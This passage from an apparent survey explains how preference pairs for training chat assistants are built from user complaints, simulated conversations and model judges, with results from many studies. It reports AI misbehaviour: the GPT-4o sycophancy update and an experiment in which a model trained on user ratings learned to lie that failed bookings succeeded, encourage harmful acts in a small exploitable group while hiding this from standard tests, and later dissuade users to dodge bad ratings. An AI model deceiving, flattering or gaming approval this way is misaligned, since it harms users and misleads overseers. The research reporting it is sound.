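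To test both, the team had OpenAI's o3 compare each model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones. After reading the user's earlier conversations, o3 chose the reply the user would probably prefer.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites with the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9% |
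| Reward model with personas | 51.3% |

Information about the user helped, but most of the improvement did not depend on it. Rewriting from scratch accounts for 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained by the first method, and an ordinary reward model accounts for 15.4 of the 18.8 points gained by the second.

In a human study, ten participants compared the trained models with the original Llama on 50 turns each. They preferred the model trained on rewrites 72.6% of the time and the one trained on user-based rewards 74.0% of the time. The participants judged on behalf of WildChat users they didn't know, so the study shows that people liked the new replies but is less informative about personalisation.

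Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that scored below the original reply and removed low-quality examples. The score on the user-based test rose by 23.4 points with this filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it.

But the filter is a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, which Peng and colleagues list among models typically trained on large sets of preference pairs. When its score for a rewrite conflicts with the user's feedback, RLHI discards the feedback. RLHI therefore still depends on the older kind of preference data, and the 2.5 points probably better indicate what unfiltered complaints can do.

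### How much the complaint itself contributes

Liu and her co-authors tested this more directly. They collected replies that users had criticised in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of chats from a site where people compare models. They had GPT-4o-mini answer the same requests again, either from scratch or using the complaint, and then trained two small models to imitate the new answers. Each cell gives the score for answers from scratch, then the score for answers that used the complaint.

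| Model | Conversations | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.65 → 24.47 |
| Mistral-7B | LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 48.97 → 41.47 |
| Vicuna-7B | WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 27.97 → 23.38 |
| Mistral-7B | WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.66 → 31.80 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written for the test. It hurt every time on WildBench, which contains longer and harder requests from real users.

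Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests. A model that has learned to infer unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely. This fits the coffee-machine example, where the revised reply answers a request the customer had not yet made. The study trained by imitation, without rejected replies, so DPO might behave differently. Still, more information about what the user wants may not always produce a better training example.

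*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses DPO. It takes the reply the user criticised as the rejected reply and samples the chosen reply from the model being trained, which is given the complaint and an instruction to improve. After each round of training, the model generates new chosen replies for the next round. The method doesn't check that the chosen reply is better than the rejected one.

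The team applied this to about 11,000 criticised replies from the WildFeedback data. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 48.66 to 51.69 on WildBench, and the 14-billion-parameter one from 55.08 to 58.30. On AlpacaEval 2, the smaller model's win rate rose from 37.69% to 46.64% and the larger one's from 36.65% to a best of 48.63%, though the gains were smaller after correcting for length. A rival method that treated praised replies from the logs as chosen made both models worse, apparently because replies that pleased users in 2023 are poor examples for a newer assistant to copy. After two rounds of that method, the smaller model fell to 37.86 on WildBench.

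Two of Wang and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their claim that DRIFT succeeds because of real complaints. Performance changed little when the model wrote the chosen reply without seeing the complaint. When they ran DRIFT on UltraFeedback, which has no user complaints, the larger model scored 59.27 on WildBench, slightly higher than with real complaints.

The pairs may work, then, simply because the rejected reply is older than the chosen one. A useful control would be to reject randomly selected WildChat replies that nobody had criticised. Liu's team ran a similar control with imitation training, and models trained on randomly selected conversations did slightly better on WildBench than those trained on criticised ones in every comparison.

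### Looking for habits across conversations

One complaint mixes a lasting preference with the details of one request. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, tried to separate the two by averaging. Their method builds no pairs and does no training. Instead it works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. For each of a user's $S$ past conversations, it compares the activations $h$ for the first reply with those for the last reply, after all the feedback:

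$$v_u = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(h_{s,\text{last}} - h_{s,\text{first}}\right)$$

When the user asks something new, the method adds a small multiple of $v_u$ to the activations. If she asks for a shorter email one day and a shorter recipe the next, averaging should preserve the shift towards brevity and mostly cancel out what is specific to emails or recipes.

The team tested this with 40 simulated users based on LinkedIn profiles, each of whom had 60 conversations with the model. A language model that knew the profile then judged replies on new topics. Qwen3-8B's Elo rating rose from 1364.0 to 1605.2, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 1341.9 to 1591.8. Elo is a rating scale from chess, on which a gap of that size means the higher-rated model wins about 80% of direct comparisons.

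In a smaller test with five of these users, the team replaced each user's directions with ones taken from other people's conversations. For Qwen3-8B, the replacements scored only 32 to 72 points lower, so much of the gain may come from preferences that most of the simulated users shared. A dataset builder could still apply the idea by keeping a wish only when the same user expresses it in several conversations.

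### When the revised reply is not better

When a user complains about a reply, the log often contains the assistant's second attempt, so a builder could take both replies in a preference pair from the conversation. Liu and colleagues gave a reward model the complaint and had it compare the two attempts. It ranked the second attempt higher 74% of the time in WildChat but only 58% in LMSYS, where most of the models were weaker. If those rankings are correct, labelling the second attempt as chosen would be wrong for 26% of the WildChat pairs and 42% of the LMSYS pairs.

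Requiring the user to be satisfied with the second attempt would help. DRIFT's first training stage used such pairs, but only 491 of 88,920 conversations contained one.

**Topic changes.** A user who moves on to something else has said little about the last reply. If a classifier mistakes the new request for a complaint, a good reply ends up on the rejected side. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid classifying messages at all. For each word $y_i$ of the old reply, they calculate

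$$A_i = \log p(y_i \mid \text{context, follow-up}) - \log p(y_i \mid \text{context})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the word after the context and the earlier words of the reply. Training then makes words with a positive $A_i$ more likely and words with a negative $A_i$ less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The extra words become less likely once the model has seen the complaint. In another, a user asks for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4. The differences are close to zero throughout, so this exchange has almost no effect on training.

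The method (also called SDPO, but unrelated to the segment-level one) raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval win rate from 49.3% to 51.9% with WildFeedback's conversations. With randomly selected WildChat conversations, the win rate reached 50.7% and the score on hard technical prompts fell slightly, so selecting conversations that contain feedback still helped.

Users sometimes object to a reply that was right. The dataset builder can usually trust a user who asks for a shorter answer or a table, because users know what they want. But a user who disputes a date or a dosage may be mistaken, and training on a rewrite that gives in would teach the model to abandon correct answers. It would be sensible to check factual complaints against another source before making preference pairs from them.

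Even a few unfair complaints can shift a reward model's boundary between helping and refusing. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 WildChat replies, each labelled according to the user's reaction. They used a language model to find complaints about justified refusals, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. Without these corrections, the reward model's accuracy on prompts that should be refused fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy on harmless prompts rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, so the corrections also made it score refusals too highly.

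**Malicious feedback.** Some users praise a model for breaking its rules. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and that in LMSYS many of these requests were attempts to get round the model's safety training. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who says she prefers unfiltered answers. Their instruction to write a safe reply is meant to counteract such preferences, but they admit it isn't foolproof.

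Users' reactions can be misleading when dissatisfied users respond more often than satisfied ones. Suppose 1,000 people receive a short answer, which suits 800 of them, while the other 200 want more detail. If 1% of the satisfied users say thanks and 40% of the dissatisfied users object, the log contains 8 messages of thanks and 80 requests for more detail. A builder who looks only at these reactions would conclude that about 91% of users wanted a longer answer, when only 20% did.

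WildFeedback has this bias too. GPT-4o found 27,711 messages that expressed dissatisfaction and 8,186 that expressed satisfaction. Shi and colleagues warn that the dataset may represent a minority of users. Even if each complaint is fair, a model trained on all of them could become too wordy for everyone else.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a possible correction. It separates whether a user likes a reply ($Y^*=1$) from whether she does anything to show it ($T=1$). A visible positive reaction ($Y=1$), such as copying the text, requires both:

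$$P(Y=1) = P(Y^*=1)\,P(T=1 \mid Y^*=1)$$

In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008. Dividing by 0.01 recovers 0.8, the share of users who were happy. But the log does not contain the 0.01. A company could estimate it by asking a random sample of users what they thought, but this brings back some of the human labelling the method was supposed to avoid.

### When approval becomes the target

A reply can please people without being good. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if people tend to prefer replies that accept what they already believe, a reward model can learn to score agreement highly. Training the chat model further against that reward model then makes it more likely to agree with false statements.

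Complaints have the same bias as praise. In Huang's WildChat data, users pushed back two and a half times as often when a reply challenged their beliefs as when it endorsed them, so rejecting every criticised reply would disproportionately remove challenges. Some of those challenges will have been wrong, but many users would also have objected to correct ones.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began rolling the update back three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

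Tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Its user tests included the same thumbs data as a measure, so a model that had learned to please people would naturally do well. Several things changed at once, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of user feedback, and thumbs clicks are a cruder signal than written complaints. But a builder who uses users' reactions both to label pairs and to test the model could miss the same problem.

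*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied a more extreme case with simulated users. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on positive and negative ratings of its own replies. In one setting, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. They gave poor ratings when the model reported the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users of a therapy chatbot were tempted by drugs or violence and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them, so the model learned to give such replies.

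When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to give it to them and behave normally with almost everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change.

The researchers designed these simulated users to be exploitable, and they concede that one of their other settings was unrealistic. The experiment shows what training on approval can produce but doesn't measure how often it happens. As with business metrics, the risk is lower with a fixed set of pairs than with repeated training on new ratings.

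### Possible remedies

Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model learned a subtler way to avoid bad ratings. It stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

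In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction in training. This should help when a flattering answer causes trouble later. However, a signal that arrives weeks afterwards is harder to connect to one reply, and some users will never find out that the advice was bad. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings were good.

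The second change is easier for a dataset builder to copy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes a user study that measures how much people like an assistant separately from its effects on their opinions, confidence and writing quality. A builder could test a newly trained model this way, and include cases where the user is wrong and the correct reply is unwelcome.

Personalisation makes the problem harder. Williams and colleagues note that models usually have no information about the paid annotators who rate them, so they can't tailor manipulation to each one. RLHI's personas give the model such information about its users. The model can use them to learn that someone likes statistics, but it could also learn that someone is easily flattered. Personas would probably be safest if they covered only matters such as length, tone and level of detail.

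### Privacy and consent

WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models, but customers who write to a shop about a missing parcel have made no such agreement. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that training on users' messages requires transparency and consent, and Liu and colleagues warn that private details from the conversations could leak from the trained model.

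Removing names and order numbers helps protect privacy, but a complaint often makes sense only with the personal details around it, such as an illness or a family dispute. Personas add another risk because they combine what someone said in many separate conversations. A company that wants to use personas should ask people for specific permission, let them see and delete their profiles, and remove their conversations from future training sets if they withdraw that permission.

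## Labelling by simulating how the conversation would continue

A real user reacts only to the reply she received. In the coffee-machine case, the shop's log might contain the customer's response to the refund or to the question about a replacement, but never both. A user simulator can generate both responses, and the builder then labels the reply with the better continuation as chosen.

Simulating the rest of the conversation is most useful for labelling clarifying questions, because their value shows only after the user has answered. For example, a customer who is asked a clarifying question may have a replacement on the way by turn three, while one who is given a refund instead is looking for another shop.

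### Double-turn preferences

Zhang, Knox and Choi label pairs this way for short factual questions whose right answer depends on what the user meant. They create one simulated user for each accepted answer and then work through five steps:

1. The model being trained writes six clarifying questions, and another model writes one direct answer.
2. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question. The simulator sees the original request, the question and the answer that this user wants.
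3. A third model reads the exchange and gives a final answer.
4. A final answer scores 1 if it exactly matches the one the user wanted and 0 if it doesn't. A clarifying question's score is the average over all the users. The direct answer gets its score in the same way, with the same answer for everyone.
5. The reply with the higher score becomes the chosen one. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

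Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant "How long is my guarantee?" The shop gives two years on new coffee machines, one year on grinders and six months on refurbished machines, so there are three simulated users:

| First reply | New machine (two years) | Grinder (one year) | Refurbished machine (six months) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two years." | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1/3 |
| "Which product did you buy?" | Right | Right | Wrong | 2/3 |
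| "Did you buy it online?" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1/3 |

The third customer replies "a coffee machine" without mentioning that it was refurbished, so the assistant still gets her guarantee wrong. Even so, asking about the product beats both other replies. Asking whether the product was bought online helps none of the customers and loses to the direct answer on the tie-break.

The method penalizes asking a question only through the tie-break. A question that scores even slightly higher than the direct answer wins, no matter how many users have to answer it without benefiting. The method also weights the three users equally, although nearly all the shop's real customers may have bought new machines.

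The team trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,960 questions, with GPT-4 as the user. A smaller simulator played the user in training to keep the models from adapting to GPT-4. The table shows F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of accepted answers it found.

| How the clarifying questions got their labels | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
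|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Reward model, no look-ahead | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Final answers after simulated replies | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Zhang, Knox and Choi put the gain over the reward model at 4–5%, and the differences in the table range from 4.4 to 5.6 points. The reward model was trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, yet training on its labels made Llama 3 slightly worse.

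The team also trained models that could either ask a clarifying question or answer directly, and reports a 3% improvement over existing methods in judging when to ask. Llama 2 was right about when to answer directly 61.9% of the time, against 57.7% for a separate classifier, but the classifier agreed more often with people about which questions were ambiguous (59.0% against 53.7%). Both can be true because the simulated labels train a model to ask when it can use the reply, and some ambiguous questions are too hard for it whether or not it asks. However, Llama 2's F1 was much lower when it could choose (24.3) than when it always asked (32.8).

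Nobody judged any pairs, but the accepted answers came from human annotators, so anyone building data for a new kind of request would have to find or pay for similar annotations.

### Scoring a reply by where it leads

Most requests have no short answer to match, and one extra turn may not settle them. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, apply the same idea to writing, coding and maths. They call their score the multiturn-aware reward. For a reply $m$ in context $h$, to a user with goal $g$, it is

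$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h,g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R(h,m,f \mid g)\right]$$

where $f$ is a possible continuation of the conversation, $R$ is a score for the whole conversation, and $\mathbb{E}_f$ means the average over continuations. The score has three parts:

$$R = S - \min(\lambda N,\,1) + J$$

$S$, the extrinsic part, measures whether the user got what she wanted. For code, it depends on whether the program passes its tests, and for documents, on how closely the text matches a reference article. The other two parts are intrinsic, meaning they concern the experience of the conversation. $N$ is the conversation's length in tokens, and $J$ is a model judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging it was.

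The constant $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. For code and maths it is 0.0005, so a conversation of 2,000 tokens loses one point, which is as much as a correct solution earns. The penalty does not increase beyond 2,000 tokens.

Simulating every conversation to its end would take too long, so Wu and colleagues look at most two turns ahead and average over three continuations. To build pairs, they have GPT-4o write several replies while GPT-4o-mini plays the user. They rank the replies by multiturn-aware reward and label a higher-ranked one as chosen and a lower-ranked one as rejected. They then add the first turn of the chosen reply's continuation to the context and repeat the process until the conversation ends. The 500 conversations for each task produced between 2,303 and 2,627 turns.

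One coding example from the paper shows what the look-ahead adds. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. In reply A, the model writes one immediately, but the function also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. In reply B, the model asks how the function should behave. A model judge rating helpfulness preferred A. Both replies got an extrinsic score of zero, because A's code was wrong and B contained no code. Two turns later, the conversation that began with B had produced a correct function, and B received a much higher multiturn-aware reward than A.

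Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on these pairs and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions:

| Version | Documents (BLEU) | Code (tests passed) | Maths (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

BLEU measures overlap in wording with the reference article. Online DPO continues training the model in the second row, using new pairs from the model's own conversations. The paper's headline figure, an 18.5% improvement in task performance, is the average of the three relative gains in the last row. The absolute gains are small. On 200 maths problems, the model went from 25 correct to 33, which could easily be luck, although all three tasks improved. Most of the improvement came from training on fixed pairs, so a builder can get much of the benefit without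 running simulations throughout training.

The team tested windows that looked one, two and three turns ahead on the document task. All three beat rewards that considered only the current reply, even when those rewards had the same extrinsic and intrinsic parts. Longer windows were generally better, and the team chose two turns as a compromise between quality and cost.

Training also made the model ask unnecessary clarifying questions more often. In a separate test of questions about short stories, it asked for clarification on 27.7% of the clear questions, up from 9.6%, and on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3%.

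In a study, 201 people each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with the original Llama, a prompted version or the trained model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original Llama, and participants spent 10.4% less time. The trained model was also 15.6% faster to use than the prompted version. One participant complained that the prompted version asked the same questions "over and over", and another complained of having to repeat information to the trained model.

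However, participants were instructed to make a genuine effort, for example by answering the assistant's questions, and had to complete at least eight exchanges. The study is good evidence that the questions help people who are willing to answer them, but it can't show how many people would otherwise have ignored the questions or left.

### When three continuations are too few

An average of three continuations is a rough estimate. Suppose the builder continues the coffee-machine conversation three times from each reply:

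| Reply | Scores of the continuations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Question | 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.5 |

The question wins by 0.1. The variances of the two sets of scores are 0.01 and 0.07, so the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01}{3}+\frac{0.07}{3}} \approx 0.16$$

The gap is smaller than its standard error. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the builder had no earlier reason to favour either reply, the chance that the refund is really better and the label is wrong is roughly 27%. With scores this variable, the builder would need about 32 continuations of each reply for a gap of 0.1 to reach two standard errors.

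Running 32 continuations for every pair would be wasteful. The builder could start with three and add more only when the result is close, or drop the close pairs. Using the same simulated customer on both sides of a pair should also help, as with whole sessions.

In Wu and colleagues' coding data, the chosen replies had an average reward of 0.49 and the rejected ones 0.21, with standard deviations of 0.62 and 0.76. Much of this spread must come from differences in difficulty between problems, which affect both replies in a pair, so it doesn't directly measure label noise. The gap between the averages also overstates the true difference, because when a builder ranks several noisy estimates, the highest is usually too high and the lowest too low.

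*Preference Tree Optimization* simulates a single continuation of each reply and keeps a pair of replies if their scores differ by at least 0.1. It also directly tests whether looking ahead helps. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B as a counsellor for virtual patients who smoked or were obese. They trained two versions for seven rounds each, one on scores given immediately after each reply and the other on scores given five messages later.

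The untrained model scored 3.45 on a combination of two questionnaires. The best model without look-ahead reached 3.78 and the best with it reached 3.98, so about three fifths of the total gain required no look-ahead. The look-ahead version scored higher in all seven rounds, but the overall difference between the two best models was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

GPT-3.5 played the patients and filled in the questionnaires during both training and testing. One questionnaire item raises the score if the therapist "shared its feelings with me", which a chatbot can do without becoming a better counsellor.

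### Predicting the reaction without writing it

Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, avoid generating a continuation at all. They wrote 30 positive messages that a user might send next, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and 30 negative ones, such as "That makes no sense!" A language model then calculates how probable each message is after a given reply $y$ in context $h$. The reply's score is

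$$s = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{f \in F^+}\log p(f \mid h,y) \;-\; \frac{1}{30}\sum_{f \in F^-}\log p(f \mid h,y)$$

where $F^+$ and $F^-$ are the two lists. If the positive messages have an average log-probability of −12 after one reply and the negative ones −15, that reply scores 3. If the averages after another reply are −13 and −12, it scores −1. The builder samples several replies and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.

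The team checked the scores against eight sets of existing preference pairs. With Llama-3-8B as the scorer, the scores matched the existing label 66.4% of the time. Agreement fell to 57.5% without the list of positive messages and to 54.7% without the list of negative ones. Fine-tuning the scorer on 100,000 pieces of written feedback raised agreement to 71.0%. A leading reward model, trained on about a million labelled pairs, reached 76.3%.

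Llama-3-8B also improved when it trained on its own replies with labels from its own scores, with its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rising from 28.7% to 33.2%. Qwen2-7B fell from 29.7% to 28.8% with labels from its own scores, but rose to 34.3% with labels from the fine-tuned Llama scorer. Llama reached 41.4% when the leading reward model supplied the labels, so a builder who already has a good reward model has little reason to switch.

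Follow-up likelihood is probably also a poor way to label clarifying questions. After the shop's assistant asks "refund or replacement?", the natural next message is "replacement, please", which is in neither list. The refund may make "thank you" more likely, even though it leads to a worse ending. Zhang, Chong and colleagues mostly tested single-turn requests, where this problem rarely comes up.

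*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes another option, a simulator that writes the user's messages and rates each assistant turn from the user's point of view. A builder could use these ratings as labels without a separate judge, but any faults in the simulator would carry over to the ratings.

### Simulated users who know too much

A simulator needs some information about the user's goal to answer questions about that goal, but giving it information that a real user would lack causes problems. Huang mentions studies in which simulated searchers and pupils had this "curse of knowledge".

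Zhang, Knox and Choi's simulated users can see the answer to the question they are asking. The team discards replies that contain the answer word for word, but a simulator can still give hints. For example, a simulated user asking which band recorded a song could add that the band came from Manchester, which someone who doesn't know the band should not be able to say.

The results give some reason to suspect this. On the 788 test questions with only one accepted answer, Llama 2's F1 was 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked first, even though there was no ambiguity to resolve. The team concludes that clarifying questions help even with unambiguous requests. That may be true, and some of the gain may come from using a different model for the final answer. But if hints explain part of the gain, the labels favour clarifying questions that elicit hints.

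The simulated writers in Wu and colleagues' document task can see the finished article. They are instructed to start with vague requests and not to copy it, but they can answer any question about length, tone or structure. Real writers often discover what they want by reading a draft and disliking it, so labels from these simulated writers will tend to overvalue asking questions and undervalue writing drafts.

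M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, control more closely what the simulator reveals. They start with a detailed description of a photograph, remove between 1 and 15 details, and turn the rest into a user's request for an image. They give the simulator the full description and instruct it to answer only what the assistant asks. The assistant's reward is the share of removed details that appear in its final description.

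This makes it possible to check where an improvement comes from. When Qwen3-8B could ask one question per missing detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% afterwards. Without questions, it recovered 14.8% before and 13.6% afterwards. So the model had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. The training used reinforcement learning, but the same measure could be used to choose the preferred response in a preference pair.

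Another approach hides the answer from the simulator. *User Simulator-Guided Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Reasoning LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (Xiang, Pan and Wei, 2026) does this for film recommendations. GPT-3.5 was given the film the user was looking for and wrote example feedback, and a smaller model was trained on those examples. In use, the smaller model receives only the conversation and the latest recommendations, and predicts what the user would think of them.

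The "preference" in the paper's title is the user's taste in films. The recommender learns from rewards that depend largely on how high the target film appears in its list, rather than from chosen and rejected replies. A builder could create preference pairs by continuing the conversation from two different lists and comparing the film's final rank.

Simulated feedback improved the recommendations in the team's tests on a set of real conversations about films, even though the simulator didn't know the target. The target was in the top ten 16.1% of the time after one turn and 27.3% after five. After five turns, the figure was 18.1% when random chat replaced the simulated feedback and 16.7% when the simulator could not see the recommendations.

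In one example from Xiang and colleagues, the target is *Joker*, but the simulated user keeps asking for Marvel films with teams of superheroes. The recommender infers that the user likes dark crime dramas and puts *Joker* first. They present this as a success. The recommendation matches the target but contradicts what the user has just asked for, so the recommender may have learned which films tend to be targets as well as how to use what the user says. Training on a pair built from this conversation would teach the same behaviour.

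### Simulated users who never lose patience

Simulated customers usually keep cooperating. Zhou and colleagues found that a simulated customer often politely tries another approach where a real one would write "This is ridiculous". This cooperation distorts any comparison between replies that ask a question and replies that give an answer.

Suppose a direct answer is worth 0.6 on average, and asking a question first is worth 0.9 if the user replies and nothing if she leaves. Asking is then better only if more than two thirds of users reply. If 80% reply to each question, asking one is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is more than the direct answer, but asking two in a row is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.58, which is less. If the simulated user always replied, both would score 0.9 and be labelled as chosen over the direct answer.

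A company with chat logs can estimate how often its customers leave instead of answering a clarifying question, and make the simulated user leave at the same rate. M R, Cherep and colleagues tried something similar by giving some simulated users a random limit on the number of questions they would answer. Surprisingly, this didn't help, even when the assistant was tested on impatient simulated users. The assistant trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the missing details, compared with 69.1% for the one trained with patient users.

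The team then tested the patient-trained assistant with 76 people, who described a picture and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. With it, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture, compared with 4.9 with the untrained model. They finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and the generated images were closer to the original. However, each question was about 21 words longer.

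This suggests that a patient simulator can still teach an assistant to ask good questions. The evidence is weaker on when to ask, because both versions trained with a fixed number of questions and never had to decide whether another was worthwhile. The participants could also see the target picture throughout and could earn a bonus for matching it, so they had the information and a reason to share it.

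M R and colleagues suspect that people stop when they feel they have explained enough, and carry on if something important is still missing. If so, the chance that a simulated user leaves should depend on how useful the latest question seems to her, instead of being fixed.

A second simulator can reveal some of these problems before training. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with a role-playing chat model did much worse when tested with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did well with both. On a checklist test, it scored 12.9 points higher in creative writing than an assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user, but the two did not differ significantly in maths or coding. Anyone building preference pairs for a writing assistant should therefore relabel a sample with a different simulator and examine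 the pairs where the winner changes.

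## Labelling by a language-model judge

A language model often scores simulated continuations, and it can also be prompted to judge the candidate replies directly, without simulation. Direct judging works for almost any conversation, including those with neither a recorded outcome nor a user reaction, but the label depends entirely on how well the model interprets the conversation.

### What the judge reads and returns

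To compare two replies, the judge needs the earlier conversation. If it receives only the latest message, it cannot detect that a reply breaks a promise made in the first turn. The builder also has to decide whether to include the turns that came after the reply. These show how the user reacted, but a mistake two turns later can make a sensible reply look bad.

The judge can either score each reply or choose between two. Scoring eight candidates takes eight judgements, while comparing every pair takes 28. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) ranked 21 judge models by each method, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.81. A model that is good at comparing replies is therefore usually good at scoring them too.

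Judges also tend to favour whichever reply comes first. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and keep the pair only if the same reply wins both times.

### A rubric for a support conversation

A rubric is a list of criteria for the judge to apply. Suppose that the coffee-machine customer has chosen a replacement. In turn three she asks the shop to email rather than phone, because she works nights. In turn four she asks what happens next. The shop's records show a delivery on Friday, and the courier can phone or email beforehand. The candidates are:

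- **Reply C:** "Great news! Your new machine will be with you on Friday, in good time for the party. The courier will ring that morning to agree a time."
- **Reply D:** "It will arrive on Friday. The courier will email you a time."

| Question for the judge | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|
| Does it answer her latest message? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it agree with what the assistant said earlier? | Yes | Yes |
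| Does it follow the requests she made earlier? | No | Yes |
| Do the shop's records support it? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it friendly? | Yes | No |

Each reply gets four out of five, although only C will wake the customer up. Counting points is a poor rule when one failure makes a reply unusable. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of 209 tasks lasting 12 to 76 turns, therefore reports a strict score alongside a weighted one. A reply passes the strict test only if it meets every requirement. *MT-Bench-101* (2024) similarly scores a whole dialogue by its lowest-scoring turn. In the support rubric, the builder could make the first four questions compulsory and use friendliness only to separate replies that pass them all, which would make D the chosen reply.

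Without the third question, C would win by four points to three. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a real system with this kind of gap. The judge built into a Singapore coffee brand's ordering assistant could mark a conversation down only for intent, brand voice or personalisation. Human reviewers found 30 recurring faults, half of which fitted none of these headings. In one test, a customer said she had a dairy allergy and then told the assistant to confirm her order anyway. The safe response was to check the cart for dairy first, but the rubric had no category for safety.

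The judge often noticed such problems. Across 220 test conversations, it wrote 114 notes about order confirmation or the contents of the cart, and it deducted the mark for "brand voice" in 113 of those conversations. The automatic pass/fail check did not use the judge's scores, so it passed all 220. In an earlier batch, the check had missed all 23 defects that people confirmed. These figures reflect the rubric and the software around the judge more than the language model's ability to find faults.

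*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, reports that judges don't reliably apply rubrics as formal rules and sometimes invent flaws or misdescribe a reply. A builder could require the judge to quote the earlier message that justifies each "no" and have a program check that the quotation appears in the conversation.

### From scores to pairs

When two scores are close, their order may be due to chance, so most builders set a minimum gap. *WavAlign* (2026) samples eight spoken replies to each prompt, averages two judge scores for each reply on a scale from 1 to 5, and keeps a pair only if the averages differ by more than a margin. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is stricter, requiring the best reply to score at least 90 and more than 1.5 times the rejected reply's score.

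Yoon, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues*, used direct comparisons instead. They wanted an assistant that could chat in the middle of a booking and then return to the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose between replies from their fine-tuned Llama model and GPT-4o-mini, using criteria such as sensibleness and natural changes of topic. They then trained the Llama model with DPO on the resulting 3,009 pairs, and human evaluators preferred it to GPT-4o 70.1% of the time.

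### PersoDPO: automatic measures of persona fit

Afzoon, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) replaced the general-purpose judge with several specialised automatic measures in *PersoDPO*. They wanted replies that suit a user's persona, a short list of facts such as "I am a vegetarian". They took 1,500 records from FoCus, a dataset of multi-turn dialogues with personas, and had six models answer each one. Three were open models (Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B) and three came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini).

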